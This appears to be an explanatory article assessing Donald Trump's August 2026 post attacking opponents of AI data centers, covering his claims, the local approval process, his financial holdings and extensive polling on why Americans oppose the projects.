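# Trump's "let Data Reign" post on opposition to AI data centers: its claims and its consequences

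## What did Trump write, and what is a data center?

On Monday 31 August 2026, nine weeks before the midterm elections, President Donald Trump responded to residents who oppose data centers in a six-sentence post on Truth Social, his social media platform. He wrote that American communities should turn down data centers only if they want to be "backwards and poor". A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Technology companies have been building them across the United States, largely to run artificial intelligence (AI), and residents near many of the sites have been trying to stop them.

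Trump published the post on Monday, though some accounts place it around 1 September, probably because newspapers were still covering it then. The Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don’t build data centers will be ‘backwards’* (2026) is time-stamped 10:39 that morning, and reporters asked Vice President JD Vance about the post the same day, according to ABC News' *Let Data Reign* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026), published on 1 September, also gives Monday. Trump put his name at the end of the post, which Gizmodo's *Trump to Communities Fighting Data Centers* treats as his signal that he typed it himself rather than leaving it to an assistant.

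### The post, sentence by sentence

The full text of the post is in Willis (2026), *Trump rages that angry towns defying his key priority will wind up*. Trump gave no figures, places or studies, but he made six claims that evidence can help assess.

1. Opponents can have only one reason. Trump's first sentence gives the wish to be backwards and poor as the "only reason" a community should not want data centers. Taken literally, one opponent with another motive refutes this, and Gizmodo found one among the replies on Truth Social, a user worried about electric bills and the water supply. The word "should" allows a kinder reading, that no *good* reason exists because the gains always outweigh the costs. That version stands or falls with the rest of the post.

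2. Hosts get "far lower taxes". Trump did not name the tax. Property tax is the likeliest candidate, since it is the one that a town collects from a large new building.

3. Hosts get "jobs all over the place". He did not separate the work of building a data center from permanent jobs, meaning jobs in running it once it is finished.

4. Other places want the projects. Trump called it good news that there are "plenty of other places that want them". If so, a town that refuses loses the money and the country keeps the industry.

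5. The industry is a "Golden Goose", and people who kill it "will only have yourselves to blame". The image comes from the fable of a goose that lays golden eggs until its greedy owners cut it open. It fits poorly with the sentence before it: if other towns are eager, a local refusal moves the goose and does not kill it. As a description of the national economy it has something behind it. Gioino (2026), in *Trump calls data center opponents ‘backwards and poor’*, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that investment in AI computing reached about 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double the share a year earlier. That figure measures what companies spend, though, and a host town may see little of it.

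6. China gains from the opposition. Trump wrote that China "could not be happier" and that the Chinese "can't believe it is happening!" Nobody can easily check the mood in Beijing. Whether slower building in America would help China in AI is a more tractable question. Trump did not allege that China is behind the protests, a charge that the data center investor Kevin O'Leary made and then, by Gizmodo's account, admitted having no evidence for.

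Trump's post does not mention electricity bills, water, noise or tax breaks. A brief by the Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research body in New York State, lists the first three among the main complaints about data centers. Within hours of the post, Vance told reporters that probably 99% of the backlash came from places where a data center meant higher utility bills. He also described Trump's message as including a duty on companies to build power plants along with their data centers, but the post contains no such condition. Trump had asked for something close to it in March, when he announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by technology companies to pay the full cost of their own power. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a report by the research service of the US Congress, notes that the pledge has no enforcement mechanism.

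Other supporters of the industry answered the objections directly. Axios' *Let data reign* summarises the investor Gavin Baker's argument that newer cooling systems can sharply cut fresh water use, that property-tax revenue can outweigh the tax breaks, and that large-load tariffs (special rates and contract terms for customers that use very large amounts of power) can protect other customers from higher bills. Baker's arguments are stronger than Trump's because in each one he accepts that there is a problem to deal with.

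Trump's silence on tax breaks matters most for his promise of lower taxes. A local government sets the total property tax it will raise each year, called the levy, and spreads it over its tax base, the total value of the property it can tax. A data center enlarges the tax base, so if the levy stays the same, everyone else's share falls. An abatement is an agreement that cuts or cancels a project's property tax for a number of years, so it shrinks or postpones that relief. Under a state sales-tax exemption, data centers pay no sales tax on servers and other equipment, which reduces the state's revenue. At least ten states give up more than $100 million a year through tax incentives for data centers, according to Gioino.

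### What the buildings do, and how big they are

The servers in a data center store, process and transmit data for users who may be far away. For AI, servers also train models by running enormous amounts of data through them, and use the finished models to process every query that users send.

Both take a great deal of electricity because of the chips they use. Ordinary computing needs only central processing units (CPUs), which draw 150 to 350 watts each in one manufacturer's data center models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). AI training uses graphics processing units (GPUs), which can draw 350 to 700 watts each and run close to their maximum for long periods. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained a large model for eight hours on a machine with eight advanced GPUs. The chips were busy 93% of the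 time on average and used 62 kilowatt-hours, about as much as an average American household uses in two days. Developers of the largest models link hundreds of such chips or more. One model needed an estimated 25.3 megawatts during training, as of April 2025, and such needs could double every year. Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, so cooling takes around 40% of a typical data center's power, while the computing equipment takes about half.

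The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, put AI's share of data center energy at 10% to 20% in 2024. But Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle are on course for more than $750 billion of capital spending in 2026, about three-quarters of it for AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026).

The same article counts about 4,000 data centers in the United States. The large projects now in planning average 62 megawatts and cost $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion each. One such project needs as much power as about 50,000 homes, using the Congressional Research Service's conversion of 100 megawatts to 80,000 homes. Sites in Virginia, the state with the heaviest concentration of data centers, averaged only 34 megawatts at the end of 2024.

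The biggest campuses are much larger. Meta is committing more than $50 billion to Hyperion, whose construction site in rural northeastern Louisiana is five miles long and a mile wide. It should reach 5 gigawatts (5,000 megawatts) around 2032, enough for some four million homes by the same conversion, and Meta is paying for ten new gas-fired power plants to supply it. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle will operate a campus for OpenAI that covers roughly 4 million square feet, according to The Pulse of NH's *Let Data Reign* (2026), or about 70 American football fields.

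Projects like these are hyperscale facilities, very large data centers that a company such as Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft builds to run its own work. Those four control most of the world's hyperscale capacity, according to the South Dakota Legislature. In a colocation facility, the owner rents space to other companies for their servers, often to many tenants in one building. The distinction between the two is not always clear. Analysts often define a hyperscale site as one with at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, and some also require 100 megawatts, a threshold the average large project in planning would not meet. Ownership is not a reliable test either. Meta owns only 20% of Hyperion and will lease the campus from funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, but Hyperion is clearly hyperscale because Meta will be the one using it.

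Data centers used about 4.7% of US electricity in 2024, and a Department of Energy study cited by Lawson and colleagues projects that they will use 9.5% to 15.3% in 2030. The wide range reflects how uncertain future demand for AI is. The forecasts may also be too high, since developers announce more than they build. Goldman Sachs expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity due in the next year or two to open on time.

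### Who decides whether one gets built

The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout that legislators received in August 2026, has the heading "No single agency approves a data center", which describes the general American situation well. It starts with the city or county, which controls land use through zoning, the rules on what an owner may build where. A project that fits the existing zoning generally goes through an administrative review, usually with no public hearing. If a project needs rezoning, the planning commission must hold a hearing before the local government decides. Much of residents' leverage therefore depends on whether a project needs rezoning.

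In Utah, a developer may also need an air-quality order for backup generators, which involves at least 30 days of public comment. A developer who wants new water rights must wait out a 20-day protest period. In the project areas of the Military Installation Development Authority, that state body makes land-use decisions instead of the local government.

Zoning applies to data centers in almost every jurisdiction, and Virginia, Texas and Illinois generally leave zoning to municipalities, according to Mondaq's *Navigating State Legislation for Building and Operating Data Centers*. The limits of that municipal power are less certain. San Marcos became the first Texas city to ban data centers when it made them ineligible under its zoning laws, and Hallas (2026) reported in *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge* that a state senator was contesting the city's power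 to do so.

Developers need electricity as well as land. Most data centers buy theirs from the local utility, which studies whether the grid can carry the new load during the few hours of the year when demand peaks. If it can't, the data center has to wait for new power plants or lines. State regulators approve the utility's rates, which determine how much of the cost other customers pay. State legislatures write the underlying laws, including those that grant the tax exemptions.

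A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on approving or building data centers, usually meant to buy time. Rochester Hills, Michigan, extended one while officials rewrote zoning standards to cover noise, vibration, light, water and electricity demand. ArentFox Schiff's *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition* uses this example to argue that a town can favour AI and still conclude that its zoning code is not ready for such buildings. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by early August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

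States have also imposed pauses. In July, New York paused state environmental permits for hyperscale data centers for up to a year. In August, the governor of Texas, a Republican, ordered a halt until officials had audited every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid. That held up about 1,800 projects, according to NOTUS's *Trump Says Communities That Oppose Data Centers Will End Up ‘Backwards’*.

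The federal government has a smaller role. It regulates wholesale power markets and interstate transmission, and some projects, such as nuclear plants or construction on federal land, need federal permits. States and localities typically decide where a data center can be built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. Trump can speed up federal permits, and ordered agencies to do so in July 2025, but he cannot overrule a county's zoning board.

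The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026, changes this only slightly. It shortens the time for filing lawsuits against energy and infrastructure projects, expands federal authority over interstate power lines and makes data center developers pay for the generation and transmission they need, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs law to speed up energy projects*. It also scales back some state powers, including the power to challenge projects over water quality. But the great majority of data centers stand on private land, as Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) point out in *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, so developers still need permission from state and local authorities, who answer to the communities Trump criticized.

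## How did Trump come to take this position?

Trump had been promoting data centers for more than a year when he wrote the post, and his reasons had hardly changed. He argued that they brought jobs and money, and that America needed them to stay ahead of China in AI. But in January 2026 he was telling technology companies to cover their own costs, and by late August he was telling communities to stop objecting.

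### Conditions on the companies

In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers. Around the same time, on a trip to western Pennsylvania, he applauded companies that were investing tens of billions of dollars in energy projects, according to *How data centers became the new midterms bogeyman* (2026), a Politico article reposted by Viral Trends Report. He also eased some federal regulations and told the government to study how data centers could use federal land, as RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise* recounts.

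Electricity bills soon made it harder to win support for this. In autumn 2025 voters removed two Republicans from Georgia's utility commission, and by February, according to the Politico article, both parties had seized on the idea of making technology companies pay for their power.

In January, Trump wrote on Truth Social that data centers were key to the AI boom but that the companies building them must "pay their own way", as the Daily Herald's *Trump seeks to quell data center rebellion* reported. The next day Microsoft promised to replenish water supplies, to ask for no property tax breaks and to keep its data centers from driving up electricity rates. Its president, Brad Smith, said Trump had made clear that the industry needed to pay for such things. Analysts at the investment research firm Capstone thought the announcement was largely messaging. Even so, Trump had accepted a central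 complaint of people who live near data centers, that they end up paying the companies' costs.

In February, Trump promised in his State of the Union address that companies would supply their own power, and in March he announced the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Standing with technology executives at the White House that month, he also told reporters that the companies "need some PR help", according to Fortune (2026). The pledge addressed the concern that residents were paying for someone else's electricity by seeking to change who pays, whereas his remark implied that the companies had a bad image and needed to explain the benefits better. Trump held both views in March, but he relied increasingly on the second over the summer.

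### Rebukes to the places that refuse

In July, after New York paused hyperscale data centers, Trump accused Governor Kathy Hochul on Truth Social of having "terminated all Data Centers" in the state for political reasons, which overstated the pause. *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (Griffing, 2026) reprints the post, which already contains most of what Trump wrote on 31 August. He wrote that taxes and jobs from data centers "amount to LIQUID GOLD", that other states want the projects, and that refusing them risks losing AI to China. But he still set the condition that the companies "must pay for their own Water and Power", with anything left over going to the state and the local community. He also directed his criticism at a Democratic governor, not at residents.

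On 23 July, Trump criticized residents at an Environmental Protection Agency event about the pledge, telling communities to stop resisting data centers, according to Raw Story's *'Read the room'* (2026). So for a while he was both making his demand of companies and criticizing towns.

Texas was more awkward, because Greg Abbott, the governor who halted projects there in early August, is a Republican. "I think it's a mistake," Trump told the news outlet Punchbowl News within days, though he added, "I'm not taking positions". According to The Texas Tribune, he argued that other communities wanted the projects and that data centers could be "bigger than oil" for the state. His tone was much milder than it had been with Hochul, whom he told to change course "IMMEDIATELY". His objection was also in tension with his statement in January that companies should pay their own way. Abbott had ordered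 officials to find out how much power and water each project would use and whether it was receiving tax breaks, and a state needs that information if it wants companies to cover their own costs.

Trump's promises had grown larger by 19 August, when he said at a White House event with cryptocurrency leaders that as a mayor or governor he would "absolutely" want a data center because the jobs and the taxes paid were "enormous". Bedayn, Levy and Bauer (2026) reported the remarks the next day in *Trump oblivious to voter fury about data centers* and noted that no candidate in a competitive race was using that kind of message. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that Trump also repeated his point from March, saying that data centers "could use a little public relations help". According to an August analysis in Egypt Independent, he claimed that data centers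 do not, or would not, make electricity more expensive.

Trump then gave an interview to Michael Cohen, his former fixer, which aired in full on 23 August. He said that communities that turn down a data center are "making a mistake", and that data centers were not taking power from the grid because "they're making their own power plants". Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* points out that this is true of only some projects, and that others will draw on the grid.

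That last remark shows how differently Trump now presented the condition. In January companies had to pay their own way. In July they still had to pay for their own water and power, but Trump listed this among the attractions for a host state. In the Cohen interview he described it as something they were already doing, and on 31 August he left it out. His policy had not changed, since the pledge still stood and Vance described power plants as the companies' duty on the day of the post. But a resident worried about electricity bills, who would have heard Trump agree with her in January, would have heard him say in August that she wanted to be poor.

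### Had Trump seen the polls?

Some coverage of the post says that Trump knew data centers polled badly when he wrote it, but the sourcing is thin. Raw Story's *Panicking Trump pushes political poison in last-ditch effort to save himself* (2026) cites Politico's Playbook newsletter, where an unnamed senior White House official said that polling on data centers "isn't necessarily great" and that Trump was aware of it but felt he had to make his case anyway. The Week's *Why is Trump defending data centers?* quotes Politico as writing that Trump "knows the polling on data centers is bad", which is not independent confirmation because it comes from the same outlet and quite possibly from the same official.

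Neither account identifies a poll, a figure that Trump was shown or when he learned of it. He could also have been aware of polling without having seen it. Raw Story mentions a July Politico poll in which support for data centers among 2024 Trump voters had fallen from 45% to 34% in six months, but nobody has said that this was the poll he knew about. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most Americans oppose data centers in their communities but did not suggest that Trump had seen the numbers. The claim is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sourcing from one outlet.

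In a memo obtained by Isenstadt (2026), in *Scoop*, Trump's longtime pollster, Tony Fabrizio, reported that registered voters opposed building more data centers without conditions by 65% to 24%, while 61% favored allowing them with conditions. He warned Republican candidates against leading with jobs or China and against dismissing local concerns, all of which Trump had done in his post. But Fabrizio sent the memo on 14 September, two weeks after the post, so it cannot show what Trump had read in August.

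Trump's own remarks are better evidence. He said in March, and again twelve days before the post, that the industry needed public relations help, which implies that he thought it had an image problem. According to The Week's summary, David A. Graham of The Atlantic argues instead that Trump no longer hears from voters who might tell him how unpopular data centers are, because he holds fewer rallies than he used to. Both could be right. Trump may have known that the projects were unpopular and blamed bad publicity, without grasping how much people minded the bills, the water use and the noise. This would fit his statements since March, but it is an inference about what he was thinking.

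### Belief in growth, or money?

The simplest explanation for the post is that Trump believes what he wrote. According to Politico, as quoted by The Week, he sees data centers as one of the "few investment engines humming in an otherwise sputtering economy". A former administration official quoted by Raw Story said Trump was "married to data centers no matter what" because nothing else was really creating jobs. The factories he had promised to bring back to America had not arrived in comparable numbers. The stock market also depended on AI. Fortune cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related investment was driving roughly 40% of earnings growth at S&P 500 companies in 2026.

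Matthew Continetti made a more sympathetic version of this case in The Wall Street Journal, arguing that Trump's populism has always had a pro-growth streak and that Trump sees economic development as the way to win a strategic competition with China. The White House gives much the same reason. In The Daily Signal's *Can Trump Save Public Perception of Data Centers?*, its spokesman Davis Ingle said Trump was turning data centers into "engines of growth and opportunity" for communities that want them.

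Trump has made the same two arguments under very different political conditions, which supports this explanation. But it explains his support for data centers better than it explains his wording. Someone who wants data centers built needs the agreement of the towns that control the zoning, and insulting them is unlikely to win it. Continetti himself advised Republicans to deal with "reasonable" concerns.

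Critics put more weight on Trump's ties to the technology industry. Semafor's *Communities opposed to data centers will end up “backwards and poor”* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg columnist who argues that technology leaders have responded to the backlash by "throwing their financial resources behind the Trump administration". Graham notes that Trump has surrounded himself with industry figures such as the investor David Sacks and Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison. AlterNet's *'Going to fight like hell'*, citing reporting by Steve Contorno, makes the stronger claim that donors use their money to obtain executive orders. But its main example is an effort to stop states from regulating AI, not a decision about where data centers go.

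Donors' influence may well help explain Trump's general commitment to AI, but it is a poor explanation for this post. Nobody has shown that a donor asked for it, and it is not obvious that donors would have wanted it. The industry was already paying for a gentler campaign to win over skeptics, and such a campaign gains little when the president calls those skeptics backwards. Axios reported on the day of the post that Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to a pro-AI political fund, had $50 million to spend on defending data centers, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin.

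### The family's holdings

Within hours of the post, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said in the group's statement *Data Centers* that it was "no mystery" why Trump took this line, because "Trump's family is invested in data centers". He named no holdings, but readers can check the claim against Trump's financial disclosures and reporting on his sons' businesses.

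Trump has money in the industry. In early 2026 his accounts bought between $500,000 and $1 million of shares in Equinix, which owns colocation facilities, and between $1 million and $5 million each of Trane Technologies and Eaton, which make cooling and power equipment, according to *Donald Trump has Invested Millions in Data Center Industry Companies* (Oladimeji, 2026). In *The Data Center Secret in Trump's Financial Disclosures*, written for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, Stockton and Slade count trades in at least 25 companies linked to data center construction or leasing, and holdings of up to $25 million in such firms at the end of 2025. Their count is broad, and includes a homebuilder that is testing small data center units on residential property and a purchase of just four shares in Crown Castle.

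The Daily Beast reported that Trump's accounts traded bonds of CoreWeave, an AI data center company, a day after his energy secretary brought the company into a major government program. But on 10 February, the day of the Equinix purchase, Trump's account sold shares in four large technology companies that were working with the White House on data centers. Fortune thought the sales looked like a bet against those companies.

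The case against his sons is less direct. Eric Trump and Donald Trump Jr. were investors in American Data Centers, which in 2025 received 20% of a new bitcoin-mining venture, American Bitcoin. The mining company Hut 8 took the other 80%, as Yaffe-Bellany reported for The New York Times. American Bitcoin was worth around $1 billion in June 2026, according to Fortune's *American Bitcoin*, so the 20% that the sons share with other investors would be worth about $200 million. Bitcoin mining also fills buildings with power-hungry computers, but it is a separate business from AI. The closer link to AI is Hut 8, which has turned to building AI infrastructure. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Family-Linked Bitcoin Miner Raises Holdings Post Debut* (2025) reports that the sons hold stakes in American Bitcoin and that the Trumps deny any conflict of interest.

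Weissman's factual claim is therefore largely right about Trump but less precise about his sons. Weissman's claim about motive is an inference. Trump was speeding up permits in July 2025, months before he bought the Equinix shares, so that purchase cannot be why he began supporting the industry. The conflict of interest remains, because an official who invests in an industry after helping it has a reason to keep helping.

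Trump maintains that he does not make the trades himself. A spokesperson told NOTUS that outside financial institutions have sole authority over his investments and use automated systems to trade. That could explain why there were so many trades, more than 3,600 in the first three months of 2026. A letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) released on 12 August quotes a Wall Street veteran who called the amount of trading unusual "by any standards". JURIST's *Trump disclosure reveals repeated lapses under ethics laws* (2026) found that Trump had paid late fees on the form covering those trades, so the public learned of at least some of them later than the law allows.

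Eric Trump gave a different account, writing that the family's assets were in a blind trust and invested in broad market indexes. The owner of a blind trust is not supposed to know what it holds, but Trump's public filings list his investments by name. NOTUS noted that Eric Trump's account did not quite match those of the White House and the Trump Organization, neither of which said what direction Trump gives his financial advisers.

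## How many Americans oppose data centers, and for what reasons?

Most Americans oppose building a data center near their homes, and opposition grew quickly in the months before Trump's post. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adult citizens between 16 June and 19 July and found that 61% opposed new data centers in their area, 14% supported them and 25% said neither (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). The center had found 49% opposed in February and March, and no other answer in its surveys on AI has changed as much. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) were opposed, so the people Trump was criticizing included more than half of his own party.

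Between 20 July and 9 August, the Pew Research Center asked a much larger sample, 10,548 adults, how comfortable they would be with a new data center in their area, instead of whether they would support one. Six in ten said they would be uncomfortable. The share was 54% among Republicans and 68% among Democrats (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*).

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 77% of respondents worried that AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares among Republicans, Democrats and independents, Volcovici and Lange reported for Reuters.

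YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reports a poll for The Economist that ran from 28 to 31 August, ending on the day of Trump's post. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* covers a poll of 1,045 likely voters on 15–17 November, after the midterms. It found that 57% would oppose a proposal to build a data center in their community, up from 52% in July. This rise can't show whether the post changed any minds, because opposition was already climbing before Trump wrote it and the November poll has a margin of error of plus or minus three points.

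### Where the 71% figure comes from

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans oppose local AI data centers, 48% strongly and 23% somewhat. Between 2 and 18 March, Gallup asked people whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Some press reports wrongly credit the 71% figure to Pew.

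Pew's closest result is that six in ten would be uncomfortable. Marquette Law School also published a 71% figure, but it is the share of voters who think the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* reports the Marquette figure straight after a set of Pew figures, so a hurried reader could easily mix them up.

### Why the results differ

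Two polls released in August put local opposition to data centers at 46% and 75%. The lower figure comes from a poll that Public First conducted with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, and appears in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). The higher figure comes from a Heatmap Pro survey of 2,045 registered voters on 8–13 August, described in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

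Much of the variation between polls depends on how they treat people with no firm view. Gallup offered four answers, all either for or against, while Annenberg let respondents say they neither supported nor opposed the projects. The last column below excludes everyone who did not take a side.

| Poll (2026) | Oppose | Support | Neither, unsure or no answer | Opponents among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
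| Gallup, March | 71% | 27% | 2% | 72% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
| ITIF, August | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |
| Rasmussen Reports, November | 57% | 35% | 8% | 62% |

Gallup and Annenberg polled at about the same time in early spring. Their headline figures are 22 points apart, but their results are nearly the same among people who took a side. The increase in opposition that Annenberg found by summer is harder to attribute to method, because support also fell. The table doesn't remove every difference between the polls. For example, Rasmussen interviews only likely voters, and its support figure is well above the others.

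Americans usually oppose data centers less when asked about the whole country than when asked about their own area. In the YouGov poll, 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good, a smaller majority than the one against building locally. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April, also found less support for building locally than nationally, though fewer than four in ten supported building nationally. But in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, more people opposed the rapid construction of data centers (64%) than opposed having one in their community (57%), according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. The word "rapid" may explain this, since people can object to the pace of construction without objecting to a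 particular data center. The Reuters/Ipsos result also means that opposition is more than a wish to have data centers built elsewhere.

Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, asked about building data centers with and without conditions and found that mentioning safeguards changes the answers a great deal. When the Rainey Center, a policy group, told voters that modern data centers recycle water, support rose by a net 31 points, the strongest effect in three rounds of its polling. Two-thirds wanted operators to sign community benefits agreements, contracts that promise something to the host community, before construction begins. *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a May memo from Global Strategy Group, describes people as receptive to local data centers that run on clean energy, though the firm was polling for a clean-energy advocacy group. Much of the opposition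 therefore depends on the terms of a project, and a company or a town could reduce it by changing them.

However, opponents feel more strongly than supporters. In Gallup's poll, 48% were strongly against and 7% strongly in favor. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in May, found that 40% would consider signing a petition against a local data center, while fewer than one in ten would take any action in support. Opponents will probably make up a larger share of the speakers at a council's public hearing than of the people polled.

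### Opponents' reasons

In April, Gallup asked opponents to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, in which Gallup includes noise. About one in five were concerned about local quality of life, including traffic and land they would rather see used for something else. A similar share gave economic reasons, such as higher utility bills or the use of taxpayers' money. Most of the remaining answers were about AI itself.

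Utility bills rank higher as a concern when respondents choose from a list. In Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief Deck* (2026), 64% picked higher utility costs for nearby families as a top concern. Climate Power is a campaign group, and its wording presented the higher costs as a fact. In April, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, concluded that people care more about what a data center might do to life in their community than about power bills. The findings differ partly because a list reminds people of worries they might not have raised themselves. The evidence does not fit Vance's estimate that about 99% of the backlash comes from places where bills have gone up. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) cites a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners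 in which only 8% of opponents lived near a data center.

People who worry about bills often complain about fairness. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted in Fortune (2026), said of the cost of new infrastructure, "It doesn't go to the developer." She expected utility customers to pay instead. People can sincerely fear this whether or not it happens.

Many people also object to how officials make decisions about data centers. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a Morning Consult survey of 2,202 registered voters on 17–19 July, found that 77% were concerned about agreements negotiated without public input, including 50% who were very concerned. The question's wording, that such deals sideline "voters who deserve a say", invites agreement, so true concern may be lower. Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026) asked people to choose between two statements. About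 half (49%) agreed that data centers often get large tax breaks and bring burdens without enough financial relief for the community. Only 16% chose the one close to Trump's promise, that data centers bring in revenue and lower residents' tax bills, and 35% were not sure.

Concern about AI itself is another reason. Half of the respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026) reports that Sharmin Hossain, a protester at a Philadelphia rally on 13 August, raised surveillance as well as climate change, water and electricity costs. Researchers at the University of Virginia tested how much such feelings matter by randomly assigning people to consider data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants or landfills. In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion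 Monitor* (2026), they conclude that people judge the other three on their own merits, but that their views of data centers reflect what they think of the AI industry.

Dislike of AI may help explain why data centers are less popular than warehouses, but it doesn't explain why opposition grew so much within a few months. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between Annenberg's two surveys, while expectations of how AI would affect the country stayed about the same. Frequent AI users were more optimistic about the technology than people who never used it, but they were almost as likely to oppose a local data center (60% versus 64%).

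### Left and right

Pew asked in January and again in the summer whether data centers were mostly good or mostly bad for five things. The table shows the "mostly bad" answers. The January figures for each party come from Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas*, and the rest come from Kennedy (2026), *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*.

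| Mostly bad for | All, January | All, July–August | Democrats, January | Republicans, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 50% | 31% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 37% | 24% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 15% | 10% |

The parties differ most over the environment, where the January gap was 19 points. Liberal Democrats account for much of it, since 66% of them saw environmental harm, compared with 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats. Conservatives are at least as worried as liberals about bills. In Climate Power's February survey, 67% of conservatives and 62% of liberals picked utility costs as a top concern. Voters on both sides also object to tax breaks, with 54% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 44% of Trump's choosing the statement critical of them.

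Republicans also became more critical during the year. By the summer, 42% thought data centers harmed nearby residents' quality of life, up from 24% in January. Pew found a similar change in rural areas, where most new data centers are planned. Half of rural residents now saw environmental harm, up from 32%. Democrats still feel more strongly than Republicans. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reported in July that attitudes had become more negative and more polarized over six months.

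### Pauses, bans and blocked projects

By August, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers, according to NationofChange. In November, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban them, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026).

New York's statewide moratorium covers only some projects. Governor Kathy Hochul's order of 14 July stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, as Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains. That would cover the average 62-megawatt large project now in planning, but not many smaller ones. The order exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education, among other uses. Projects can also go ahead if the department had judged their applications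 complete before the order took effect, according to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

The pause lasts until another state agency finishes a study of how data centers affect the grid, water, air and host communities. The study must include a public hearing. Hochul expects it to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that the state legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a 20-megawatt threshold. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the value of the halted development at $10 billion.

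The best-known national count comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI company 10a Labs. The tracker's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition "blocked or delayed" in the first quarter. Some retellings wrongly describe all 75 as cancelled. The free summary does not separate blocked projects from delayed ones, and the company sells the project-level data that would. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026), so the first quarter of 2026 alone reached more than four-fifths of the previous year's total.

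The count could overstate what opponents achieved. A delayed project may still open, and TechRadar reports that developers have begun suing over rejections, with some success. Opposition may also be only one of several causes of a delay. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, argue that aging grids and slow connections threaten the building boom far more than residents do. The count could also understate the effect of opposition, because a tracker of public disputes is likely to miss developers who avoid a hostile county and never announce a project there. Hatfield gives at least 1,500 data centers in development in February, so 75 would be roughly one in twenty.

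The growth in organized opposition is clearer. Data Center Watch counted 833 active groups, up from 396 at the end of 2025. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria during the quarter, and the proposals came from both parties.

### Is wanting to be poor the only reason?

Trump's first claim is false as he wrote it. Opponents of data centers give many reasons, and about a fifth of the opponents in Gallup's survey object on economic grounds, because they expect higher bills or other costs and want to avoid becoming poorer.

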